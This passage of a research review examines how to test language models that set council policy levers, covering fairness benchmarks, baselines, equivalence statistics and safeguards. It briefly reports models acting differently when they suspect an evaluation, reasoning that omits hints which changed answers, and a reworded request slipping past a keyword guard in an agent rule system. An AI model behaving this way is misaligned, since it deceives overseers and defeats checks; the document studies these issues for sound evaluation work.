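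The ranking is also weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a policy goal, because the prompts contain none. In one question, the pirate's share is worth $58 out of $241, slightly under a quarter, and the pirate values two of the other shares at $73 and $93. The $58 share is unacceptable if the goal is that nobody should prefer another share, but acceptable if the goal is that everyone should get at least a fifth of the treasure. Without a goal there is no right answer, and no model could have matched everyone's answers because people disagreed with one another.

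A model can even lose points here for behaviour that an official would want. When everyone's share was visible, people accepted 86% of the same kinds of division, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. This strictness would suit a council that had promised an envy-free division, but it would hinder one that had to share out items that don't divide evenly. Swaps are a clearer case, because people accepted fewer than half of those that would have left both pirates at least as well off, while every model accepted more than 80%.

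The form of the question changed the models' reasons as well as their answers. Han and colleagues read the written reasoning of three models. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they more often checked whether it came to a quarter of the total or whether another share was better. DeepSeek-R1 judged 25% of shares fair when asked if they were acceptable and 46% when offered a swap, while people moved in the opposite direction, from 73% to 31%. A designer who chooses between these two questions therefore also chooses a fairness criterion, perhaps unknowingly.

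A model can also agree closely with people without judging whether a division is fair. When the researchers trained Phi-4 on the human answers, its agreement improved on some questions, largely because it had learned to give the most common answer whether or not the division was fair.

### Balancing two aims over many decisions

A council usually has to balance more than one aim, such as helping poor households and keeping costs down, over months of decisions. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* describes a test of this in which a model acts as the mayor of a small town. Each round, the mayor gives a question to one of twelve workers, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The worker earns a commission whether or not the answer is right, and if the answer is wrong, the mayor can try another worker. The test has 63 series of 50 questions, and each series lasts about 100 rounds.

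Giving every question to the best few workers yields more correct answers for the cost but leaves the others with no income. The score multiplies the two aims:

score = (1 − Gini coefficient of tasks per worker) × (correct answers / cost).

The researchers tested twenty models and several simple rules. These are some of the results:

| Who chose the worker | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
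|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient workers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (1st of 20 models) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-chat (10th) | 0.48 | 56.9 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (15th) | 0.52 | 46.4 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

(The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, presumably because the researchers averaged over the 63 series.)

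Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Two simple rules, favouring whoever has had the fewest tasks and pursuing efficiency alone, outscored all 20 models. But another simple rule, choosing among the better half of the workers, scored 17.0, lower than any model.

How to interpret the ranking depends on what the models were told. The researchers told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and to expect regular reports of the Gini coefficient and the return on cost. As in Wang and colleagues' tax simulation, the prompt left out that the score would multiply the two aims. A model that gave correct answers more weight than the researchers did would therefore lose points without having made a mistake.

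GPT-5-High's last place is harder to justify. It produced the least equal allocation of all twenty models, and only Grok-4's was less efficient. The other eighteen models did better on both aims, so GPT-5-High would rank below them however equality and efficiency were weighted.

The researchers attribute this to trust in reputations. The mayor began with a table of each worker's results on standard tests, and GPT-5-High tended more than DeepSeek-V3 to give work to those with good results (correlations of 0.80 and 0.56). This can only be part of the reason, since the two models followed the workers' actual returns about equally closely (0.74 and 0.76). The prompt may also have encouraged the mistake. It said the opening description of the workers included their costs, but the table listed only test results, so an able but expensive worker looked like good value until the first reports came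 in.

Other pairs of models from the same company show the same tendency. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5-High scored lower than GPT-5-chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.7, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.2. Claude Opus 4 scored 24.7, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.0. Opus was fairer than Sonnet but scored lower because it was less efficient. The six models with the longest average output all ranked 14th or lower.

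The researchers tested whether long answers cause low scores by telling nine of the models to explain each choice briefly, or in a single short sentence. They conclude that less thinking makes models more utilitarian, lowering fairness and raising efficiency. Their figures support only the drop in fairness. With one-sentence explanations, inequality rose for eight of the nine models, but efficiency rose for only five.

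The effect on the score, estimated roughly by multiplying average equality by average efficiency, also differed between models. Limiting explanations to one sentence cut the score from about 32 to 23 for DeepSeek-V3, which normally answers without long reasoning, but raised it from 18 to 21 for GPT-5-High and from 21 to 24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the two reasoning models still wrote about two thirds as much as before, while DeepSeek-V3's output shrank by almost nine tenths. So some room to write helped DeepSeek-V3, but there is no sign that the longest reasoning helped the other two.

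Adding an instruction about fairness helped GPT-5-High more than shorter answers did. The instruction said that the mayor must be fair and that greater fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. With it, equality rose from 0.41 to 0.56 and efficiency fell from 44 to 38. The score rose from 18.0 to 21.5, which would still have ranked near the bottom.

### Treating groups alike

Policy goals often assume equal treatment of men and women without stating it, and bias tests check whether models keep to this constraint. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on twelve such tests. Many change only a detail, such as a patient's ethnicity or a job applicant's gender, and record whether the model's answer changes. The researchers grouped the tests by how much harm a biased answer could do, which they classed as severe in medicine, law, recruitment and mental health;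 moderate in education and translation; and mild in news summaries.

The scores below are for three Llama models, with 100 as the best possible.

| Possible harm | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 45.7 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Moderate | 37.7 | 46.3 | 26.7 |
| Mild | 41.0 | 52.7 | 55.0 |

The average score on severe harms stays flat as model size increases, but scores in specific areas change substantially in opposite directions. In recruitment, the score rose from 13 for the smallest model to 22 and 47 for the larger ones. On messages from people under stress, it fell from 64 to 20 and 12.

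Part of that fall comes from refusals, which have little to do with biased judgments. The 3-billion-parameter model refused to answer more than 6,200 of the prompts about stress, and the scoring counted the empty answers as unfair. The refusals followed words such as "teenager", so they could still harm a group by leaving a teenager in distress without an assessment. But they reflect the model's safety training, and a differently trained model of the same size might have answered.

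A model can also look fair because it performs poorly for every group. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Llama models were only 12 to 25% accurate, and their results differed between groups by just 1.3 to 1.7 points. The commercial models were 46 to 60% accurate but had gaps of 5 to 7 points.

In another comparison within one model family, GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.9 overall and GPT-4.1 scored 47.5, with severe harms counted three times as much as mild ones.

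The results for reasoning are mixed. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 64.3 on severe harms, while Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 53.9. On moderate harms, o4-mini trailed them by 12.7 points. Mekky and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps in medicine and mental health because these tasks need careful planning. However, about half of o4-mini's lead on severe harms comes from GPT-4.1's poor results, and one of the two medical tests measures whether misleading hints cause the model to make mistakes, which isn't about groups.

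Two model families can behave quite differently when making loan decisions. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the records of loan applicants from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They assessed equal opportunity, among other things, which they measured as the difference between a model's approval rates for creditworthy women and creditworthy men.

Size mattered for Gemma, Google's family of open models. The larger models predicted repayment noticeably better, and the gap between women and men also changed. On the American data, the gap was 13 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions and 17 for the 27-billion-parameter one. For Llama, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters changed little, and the gaps on the same data were 2 and 3 points.

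Llama's small gaps may come from giving every applicant the same answer rather than from fairness. Azime and colleagues found that models often approved everyone or refused everyone, which leaves no gap between women and men. The basic 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a gap of zero in all three countries, as did a dummy program the researchers built to refuse every loan. When the models received the records in a standard data format, none predicted repayment better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that banks have used for decades.

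Accuracy and the gap between women and men also varied with how the application was written. The same facts can be given to the model as a list of fields or as a sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan for her education. A comparison of two model sizes in one format may therefore not hold in another.

### Why these comparisons rarely isolate size

To measure the effect of size, researchers would need models that differ only in their number of parameters. Models from different companies differ in many other ways. GPT-5.6-Terra and Phi-4, for example, learned from different texts, came out at different times and were trained differently to answer people. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also don't publish the sizes of their main models, so although GPT-5.6-Terra is very likely larger than Phi-4, nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

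Training can matter more than size. The small Qwen model, for example, overtook its larger relative. Training can also make a model belong partly to two families. The DeepSeek-70B model in the pirate experiment is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

Even models in the same family usually differ in more than size. In *HALF*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model is version 3.1, and the two smaller ones are version 3.2. Meta made those two by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate bigger ones, which may preserve abilities that a small model trained from scratch would lack. Users can compress a model further by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which saves memory without changing the parameter count but can make the answers worse. A council that runs a compressed model on its own computer may therefore get worse results than a study of the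 full version suggests.

Refusals and format failures distort these comparisons too, since their frequency also varies with size.

The cleanest test of reasoning keeps the model the same and varies how much it may write. *Sanzaru* did this with a Qwen model in its bomb game, and teams succeeded almost three times as often with unlimited reasoning as with none. GPT-5-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave longer answers as mayors but saw no such benefit, possibly because everyone in the bomb game knew what counted as success. Extra reasoning can help a model work out how to defuse a bomb, but the mayors also had to decide how much weight to give equality, and a model doesn't learn what the researchers had in mind by reasoning for longer.

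### Which findings hold up?

| Study | Task | Models compared | Finding | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damle and Faltings | Choose projects from residents' votes | Qwen2.5 with 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters | Larger models gave more usable answers overall and did better with votes in sentences | The prompt's wording mattered more; Llama showed no such pattern with sentences |
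| Le and colleagues | Say whom a policy affects | Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion | Large model far ahead until the small one was trained | Automatic labels in both training and test |
| Han and colleagues | Judge one's own share | Seven models, from 14 billion up | Agreement with people did not rise with size | No stated goal; different companies and training |
| *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* | Balance equality and efficiency | Twenty models, most of unknown size | Several reasoning models near the bottom | Models did not know the formula |
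| Mekky and colleagues | Treat groups alike in twelve tests | Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion | No trend on severe harms | Refusals; two versions of Llama |
| Azime and colleagues | Approve or refuse loans | Gemma with 9 and 27 billion, Llama with 8 and 70 billion | Size mattered for Gemma, little for Llama | Some models gave everyone the same answer |

The evidence is strongest that larger models are better at reading a situation and returning an answer that follows the instructions. Among Qwen models not trained on the task, the larger one was much better at identifying whom a policy affects, and the largest stayed within the format and budget most often. But Jadhav and More's smallest model returned a usable answer every time, so a large model may have little room to do better when the format is short and fixed. Training on the task can also close the gap in reading a situation.

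The tests that depend on values show no similar trend. Models differed widely in how much they agreed with people about fairness, how they balanced equality and efficiency, and how equally they treated groups, but these differences didn't consistently follow model size or reasoning. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones would probably make fewer plain mistakes, such as leaving most of a budget unspent, but greater ability alone doesn't give a model information about which balance a town wants.

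## How can a test show that the model, and not the set-up, produced the result?

Most of the results so far have more than one possible explanation. A good score can come from a subsidy that almost any method would have chosen, and a bad score can come from a fallback or from a prompt that left out the goal. Several checks can help separate the model's contribution from the set-up's.

The program around a model can account for nearly the whole score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which an AI agent downloads trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits a clean list. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The program around the models retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the list, so the models had very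 little to do. The scores didn't reveal this because they were based on the format of the list and the log, and a list of invented records scored as well as the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues then had the models do the work instead of the old program, and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither change would have been enough alone. When the old program did the work, seven models tied under both ways of scoring.

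### Change the goal and nothing else

If a model turns goals into decisions, a different goal should usually lead to different decisions. A test can check this by running the same households, levers and seeds twice, once with "cut inequality in energy burden" in the prompt and once with "cut the total cost". If the model chooses the same lever settings both times, it probably didn't use the goal. It may have copied a number from an example in the prompt, or learned in training that subsidies tend to be about that size.

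Comparing a model's answers to prompts with two different goals is a useful test only if the goals call for different decisions. In EqGrid, Jadhav and More's simulated energy market, nobody pays for the subsidy. A large subsidy may therefore reduce both inequality and bills, and a model could reasonably give the same answer to both prompts. Searching the possible policy settings without a language model shows whether the best settings for each goal differ.

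The levers might also change because the model reacts to any new wording. To measure this, a third prompt replaces the goal with an irrelevant sentence. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of placebo to study games between models. It replays a decision with only one block of text changed, and the dummy text begins "The sky is blue."

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) varied the goal given to models in a simulated company. Each model assigned tasks to four workers for 30 rounds. Larger tasks paid more, whoever did them, but the company earned most when its most productive workers got the largest ones. Models were told in some prompts to maximise revenue and in others to equalise pay, and the score averaged their success at each. Equal pay cost about 30% of revenue, so a model that ignored the goal and always equalised pay would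 have scored about (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. Of 16 models, 15 scored at least 0.92, which shows that they responded to the goal.

The three models disagreed when the prompt gave both goals without saying how to weigh them. On a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (maximum revenue), GPT-4.1 averaged 0.00, GPT-5 0.23 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.69. All three had scored at least 0.95 when given a single goal, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

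### Compare it with decisions that need no model

A model that responds to the goal may still do no better than a much simpler method. The most useful comparison for a lever is the best constant decision. In EqGrid, this would mean trying a range of fixed subsidies on practice populations and testing the best one on new populations. Choosing the constant on the test populations would give it an unfair advantage.

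A test can also compare the model with a subsidy fixed at the model's own average decision. If the fixed subsidy does as well, then adjusting it every six hours added nothing. Comparing the model with random choices within the permitted range shows how easy it is to do well on the task. In the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, random choice beat 15 of 20 models.

An agent that does nothing is also a useful baseline. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some of these tasks, the right response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the booking database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. By contrast, a do-nothing agent passes none of the 397 validation tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use tools on a person's behalf.

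Constant answers can also beat a carefully written prompt. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort conditions in rules. Code can settle whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment. Detailed instructions with worked examples led the models to agree on 71 conditions they had previously disputed, but their shared answer was right for only 57.7% of them. Answering "code can settle it" every time would have been right for 74.6%. (A language model supplied the reference answers, so both figures are approximate.)

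A council can use a simple method when it performs best, but somebody still has to match the method to the goal. In the simulated company, simple rules that picked the best-looking assignment each round also scored above 0.90. These rules replaced the model's calculation but not its reading of the prompt, because Fish and colleagues had to choose a rule for each goal.

### Move one lever at a time

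A model may control four levers when only one affects the outcome, as the subsidy did in EqGrid. Researchers can measure each lever's effect by moving it from its lowest setting to its highest while holding the others at ordinary values. They should also test some random combinations of settings, because some levers only matter in combination. A price ceiling, for example, may have no effect until the price floor is close to it.

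The model also has to use the options the test gives it. Zhang and colleagues built a version of their test in which the model made only one decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault. No model skipped in any of the 120 episodes. More episodes of the same kind could not have shown whether skipping was a good idea, because there were no skips to compare with the retries. After the researchers limited the number of requests, the models skipped in 38 of 120 episodes.

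A policy test should report the range of values the model chose for each lever and how changing that lever affects the outcome. If the model always sets the carbon allowance to the same number, or if changing the allowance has no effect, the test provides no evidence about the model's judgment of carbon allowances.

### Count the answers that never arrived

The reasoning model's score in EqGrid mostly reflected the fallback. To reveal such cases, a report should give the number of unusable answers and three scores: one with fallbacks included, one for the model's own decisions alone, and one for using the fallback for every decision. The first score helps in choosing a system, and the other two help in judging whether the model understands the goal.

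Leaving out the failures can also introduce bias, because a model that fails mostly on difficult cases will look better on the rest. Comparing two models on the cases that both answered is fairer. In a simulation where one decision affects the next, rerunning whole days with a larger token budget or a simpler output format makes more sense.

Failures can also come from the program that reads the answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that extracts the final number from a model's answers to a set of school maths problems. The answers stayed the same, but measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Reading 20 raw answers by hand would probably reveal a problem of this size.

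Even a score of zero can have different causes. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B both scored zero once they had to do the work themselves. GPT-4o-mini submitted nothing, while Llama's submissions contained no correct records.

### Reword, reorder and repeat

Repeating a run reveals instability like that of the St. Louis waiting lists. Rewording the prompt and shuffling the households or options reveals decisions that depend on details meant to be irrelevant. Han and colleagues note that repeating a run is uninformative when the model is set to always give the same answer to the same prompt, but rewording the prompt still helps.

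Some changes to the set-up have little effect. Fish and colleagues asked six models to choose between money now and more money later, and gave the user one of 36 names. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the interest rate implied by their choices, and the names for 0.3%. But a name is a small change, and when Rhodes reworded borderline legal conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed its answer in 33% of cases and GPT-4o in 44%. For clear conditions, the figures were 5% and 7%.

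Letting a model see its earlier answer can also change the result. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2, to divide a treatment recommendation between two patients, then gave them one more sentence about the patients, for example that one was a veteran. In one arrangement the models could see their first answer, and in the other they started afresh. The effect of the extra sentence differed significantly between the arrangements in 16 of 32 comparisons. In 11 of these, models that saw their earlier answer moved further towards the second patient, and in five they moved less. A council that resets a subsidy every month would also have to choose whether to show the model last month's decision. Gibson and colleagues connect the difference to models recognising an evaluation, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently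 in real use.

Averages can hide bad runs. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues' repaired test, with 50 runs per model.

| Model | Average score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.00 |

The averages for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by only 0.006, but for a payment system, a run that produces nothing useful could matter far more than that difference. An average can also describe a decision that the model never makes. In the simulated company, Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19 between equal pay and maximum revenue, but every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8.

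However, consistency doesn't make an answer right. Rhodes repeated a model's readings of the same records five times and found that stable readings were no more common for conditions that code could settle than for those that needed judgment. Only 20 conditions reached this test, but the result makes sense, because a model that always takes "low income" to mean low education will make the same mistake each time.

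### Score it on criteria the prompt did not name

A model told to reduce the Gini coefficient may do so in a way that no councillor would accept. The example of the council's three households, with energy burdens of 20%, 12% and 5%, shows how to detect this with other measures.

| Decision | Gini | Highest burden (%) | Households that pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.27 | 20 | 0 |
| Raise the richest household's bill to €360 | 0.12 | 20 | 1 |
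| 40% discount for the poorest, paid by the richest | 0.12 | 12 | 1 |
| 40% discount for the poorest, paid equally by all three | 0.18 | 14.7 | 2 |

The second and third decisions produce the same Gini coefficient, but only the third helps the poorest household. The last column matters to a council that has promised not to raise anyone's bill.

The council should list its criteria before it sees any results, because with enough measures, almost any policy will look good on at least one. If the model scores poorly on a criterion the prompt didn't mention, the cause may be that omission rather than a mistake by the model.

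A single score can mislead even researchers who plan carefully. Zhang and colleagues had publicly committed to the hypothesis that steadily growing difficulties harm agents more than constant ones. GPT-5's results supported it under the scoring they had named in advance (p = 0.034), but the effect disappeared when they compared the same submissions with the true records.

### Try another town, then change the conditions

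A prompt that works in EqGrid's Budapest community may depend on local conditions, such as how many households heat with gas. Researchers should repeat the test in places with different incomes, homes and climates, without adjusting the prompt or the baselines after seeing the new results.

A model's tendencies can reverse in a new setting. In Rhodes' study, GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models on laws and financial guidance, where it mistook only 1% of the conditions that need judgment for ones that code could settle. On the operating rules of an AI credit agent, it made this mistake for 71% of them, more than any other model, though that figure rests on just 24 conditions. Other tendencies are more stable. When Han and colleagues replaced their pirates with siblings, competitors and refugees, the models still judged envy-free divisions fair more often than people did.

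Shocks test whether the model adapts. The council could double the price of electricity at noon, add a week of hard frost or cut a third of incomes. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents in a game with every difficulty switched on, then with one at a time to find out which lower performance. That order would be sensible here too.

A model also has the best chance of beating a constant when conditions change. If they hardly change, a fixed subsidy may be close to ideal all year. In one of Fish and colleagues' tests, models had to set prices while demand drifted or moved in cycles. Gemini 3 Pro closely anticipated the changes in 10 of 12 markets, while GPT-5 adapted far less well. This difference might not have appeared if demand had been steady.

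### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

Jadhav and More write that using a laptop-sized model "costs no statistically detectable equity". That is true of their data, but it doesn't establish that the models perform equally well. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, explains that a non-significant result can also occur when there is too little data to detect a difference.

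The comparison of the language model with the fixed rule gives a rough idea of how many seeds would be enough. The model's Gini coefficient was lower by 0.025 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.052. Half the width of this interval is 0.0275. For five paired differences, the half-width equals 2.78 × s/√5, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between seeds. So

s = 0.0275 × √5 / 2.78 = 0.022.

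Suppose the council wants to know whether a small model loses 0.005 compared with the largest one, which is about a tenth of the policy's benefit. The number of seeds it needs is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²,

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With s = 0.022 and d = 0.005, n is about 150.

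The difference between two language models may vary less from seed to seed than the difference between the model and the rule did, and halving s would cut the number of seeds needed to 38. The estimate of s is also very uncertain because it comes from only five seeds. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.013 to 0.063, so the test could need anywhere from 55 to 1,250 seeds. A pilot with 20 or 30 seeds would give a more precise estimate. The model's own energy use is not an obstacle, because the 600 decisions in 150 simulated days would take the largest model about 165 watt-hours by Jadhav and More's estimate.

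Showing that two models are equally good requires an equivalence test, not a test that detects differences. The council first sets a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It then tests two claims: that the small model is worse by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least the margin. If the council can reject both, it concludes that the models are equivalent within that margin. In practice, it checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

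Often only one side matters. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for a model that is cheaper or simpler than its rival, where the question is only whether it is worse by more than the margin. The seeds required for a margin of 0.005 are as follows:

| Question | Formula | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models differ? | ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.022/0.005)² | 152 |
| Is the small model less than 0.005 worse? | ((1.64 + 0.84) × 0.022/0.005)² | 120 |
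| Are they within 0.005 of each other? | ((1.64 + 1.28) × 0.022/0.005)² | 166 |

The last two rows assume that the models really are equally good. If the small one is 0.002 worse, the 120 seeds become about 330, because the test has to separate 0.002 from 0.005. (Singh uses 0.84 for equivalence in both directions too, which would give 120 seeds. With that many, the data would reject both claims only about 60% of the time.)

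Researchers who don't want to choose a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For EqGrid's comparison between its model and a fixed rule, that margin is about 0.046, as large as the model's improvement over having no policy. The difference between the model and the rule was "not significant", but the data fall far short of showing that the rule is as good as the model.

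A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four models showed a significant difference, but it was at most 4.8 points, so the versions still counted as equivalent. Ten points is a wide margin, and a stricter reader might not consider the versions equivalent.

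Published claims rarely let readers judge this. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had set a margin in advance for what counts as equally good. Models with equal averages may also make different decisions. In 145 comparisons where the compressed model and the original had identical accuracy, the two models got different questions right in 128. Two models that rank applicants for heating grants could likewise produce the same Gini coefficient while paying different families, so a council should also count how many households would get a different decision.

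### Can the model's written reasoning serve as evidence?

A model's written reasoning is good evidence of how it understood the goal only if its decision depended on that reasoning. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it shows what influenced the answer. When it is faithful, reading it seems a quicker way to find out how the model understood the goal. For example, if the model writes "affordable means spending less than 10% of income", an official can see the definition it used.

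*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by a user. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, so a larger model's reasoning isn't necessarily more honest.

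An official who reads only the short justification beside a payment may also miss an influence that appears in the full working. A keyword search found acknowledgments of an influence in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. These rates aren't precise, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A council can adapt this method, although multiple-choice hints are quite different from policy goals. It could put an example with a 40% subsidy in the prompt, then change the subsidy in the example to 20%. If the model's subsidy follows the example but its reasoning mentions only poor households, the reasoning leaves out the example that drove the decision.

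*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises 2025 research which found that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed. A model working out a complicated levy may depend on its intermediate steps, but one that returns a single familiar subsidy figure may not, so its explanation deserves less trust.

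A model's notes can match its behaviour well. In Fish and colleagues' pricing test, Gemini 3 Pro estimated in its notes how fast demand was drifting and where it stood in its cycle, and its prices followed those changes. By contrast, the reasons models gave Han and colleagues for accepting a share of treasure depended mostly on how the question was asked, so a criterion stated in response to one prompt may not carry over to another.

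A test can also check whether the model's stated reasoning affects its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's working and measures whether the rest of the answer changes. A council can run a similar test by changing the facts it gives the model. Suppose the model writes that it raised the subsidy because 30% of households can't keep warm. If the council changes only that figure, to 5%, the subsidy should fall. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

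Asking a second model to check the reasoning is a poor substitute for a test, because it may share the first model's misreading. Rhodes had programs written to check legal conditions and compared their results with a judge model's. Programs that agreed with the judge on some cases usually agreed on new ones too. But agreement only weakly predicted whether code could settle a condition at all. Code could settle 56% of conditions at the lowest level of agreement and 79% at the highest, and the share did not rise steadily in between.

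## What safeguards and legal duties apply before such a system is used?

A model that passed every test can still make mistakes on later cases, so a council also needs safeguards that work when the model is wrong. The simplest are limits in ordinary code that runs after the model has answered.

### Limits outside the model

Suppose a model proposes monthly payments to the three households from the council's €60 fund. A short program can check that no payment is negative, that no household gets more than its bill and that the total stays within €60. These checks would catch a misplaced decimal point that turned €46.67 into €4,667, but they would accept a proposal to give all €60 to the richest household.

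The council could add an income limit to rule that out. Doing so would write part of its definition of equity into the code, so councillors should approve the limit themselves.

The council also has to decide what happens to a proposal that fails the check. EqGrid's grid check scales all trades down by the same factor, and a payment program could do something similar. If the model proposes €60, €40 and €20, which is twice the fund, there are at least three ways to repair the proposal:

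| Repair | Payments (€) | Burdens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every payment | 30 / 20 / 10 | 14 / 10 / 4.7 |
| Take €20 off every payment | 40 / 20 / 0 | 12 / 10 / 5 |
| Pay from the top of the list until the money runs out | 60 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 12 / 5 |

A programmer who treats picking one of these as a technical detail is still choosing who gets help. Rejecting the whole proposal avoids this choice, but then who gets help will depend on the fallback.

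Limits are harder to write for an agent that can take actions than for a system that only returns numbers. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's rule system for such agents. One layer compares the user's requests with a list of forbidden ones, by keyword or meaning, and blocks matches such as "delete every contact in CRM" (a customer database) before they reach the agent. In the demonstration, a reworded request gets past this layer. Another layer scans the code the agent is about to run and waits for human approval if it finds a sensitive operation. This layer is harder to evade because it checks what the agent is about to do rather than how the request is worded.

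With the full set of rules, which also includes step-by-step instructions, three models completed between 66% and 82% of the tasks in the harder of two tests, up from between 28% and 50%. Some rules warned the agent about particular data services that had caused failures in that test, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. A council could require approval for every payment in the same way, but the approving official would still have to notice if the money was going to the wrong family.

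### Correcting decisions between groups

Other programs adjust a model's outputs so that they meet a group fairness criterion. Suppose a model scores applications for heating grants from 0 to 1, and the council wants equal opportunity, meaning that needy rural and needy urban households are equally likely to get a grant. In this invented example, the council changes the cut-off for each group:

| Cut-off | Needy rural households reached (of 40) | Needy urban households reached (of 20) |
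|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 24 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| 0.4 rural, 0.6 urban | 32 (80%) | 16 (80%) |

The second row meets the criterion, but two needy urban households lose their grants. The council could instead keep the urban cut-off and lower the rural one until grants reached 36 rural households (90%), which would cost more.

Separate cut-offs require the council to know each applicant's group. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a method that needs this information only for a set of past examples. It also works with commercial models whose parameters are secret:

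1. Prompt the model for its probabilities instead of a decision. In a test about income, the prompts ask whether a person earns more than $50,000 and, given each possible answer, what the person's race is.
2. Compare these probabilities with the true answers in the past examples, and correct them where they are systematically too high or too low.
3. Train a small, conventional program on the corrected probabilities, with the fairness criterion built in. This program makes the final decision.

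The method relies on a mathematical result that, for the common group criteria, the most accurate decision satisfying the criterion depends only on probabilities of this kind. If the model estimates them poorly, the result is of little help. Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models. It kept accuracy high while reducing the differences between groups, and when there were few past examples, it did better than a fair classifier trained directly on the records.

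The method also has a model guess people's race, which a public body may find hard to defend. In the humanities grants case, the court ruled the cancellations unlawful partly because race was used to choose the grants.

If the council has plenty of records, it may not need a language model for this job. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional methods for reducing bias with eight that rely on prompting, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The six tasks involved predicting income, reoffending or loan default while treating people fairly by sex, race or age. On average, the conventional methods did 48 to 60% better on the fairness measures and were 11% more accurate. Stronger language models didn't change the result. Training the language model on all the records helped, but didn't make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

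Earlier studies had made prompting look better, partly because their test sets had equal numbers of people from each group and equal numbers of each outcome. Li and colleagues found that balancing the test sets this way improved the language models' fairness scores by 36 to 138%. Real applicants aren't balanced this way, so a council should test on the mix of applicants it gets.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Li and colleagues tested prompts that give the model a few examples and let it decide, whereas Xian and colleagues leave the decision to a conventional program. The datasets in the comparison were also large, with about 6,000 to 49,000 records, while the advantage over training directly on records was clearest when data were scarce.

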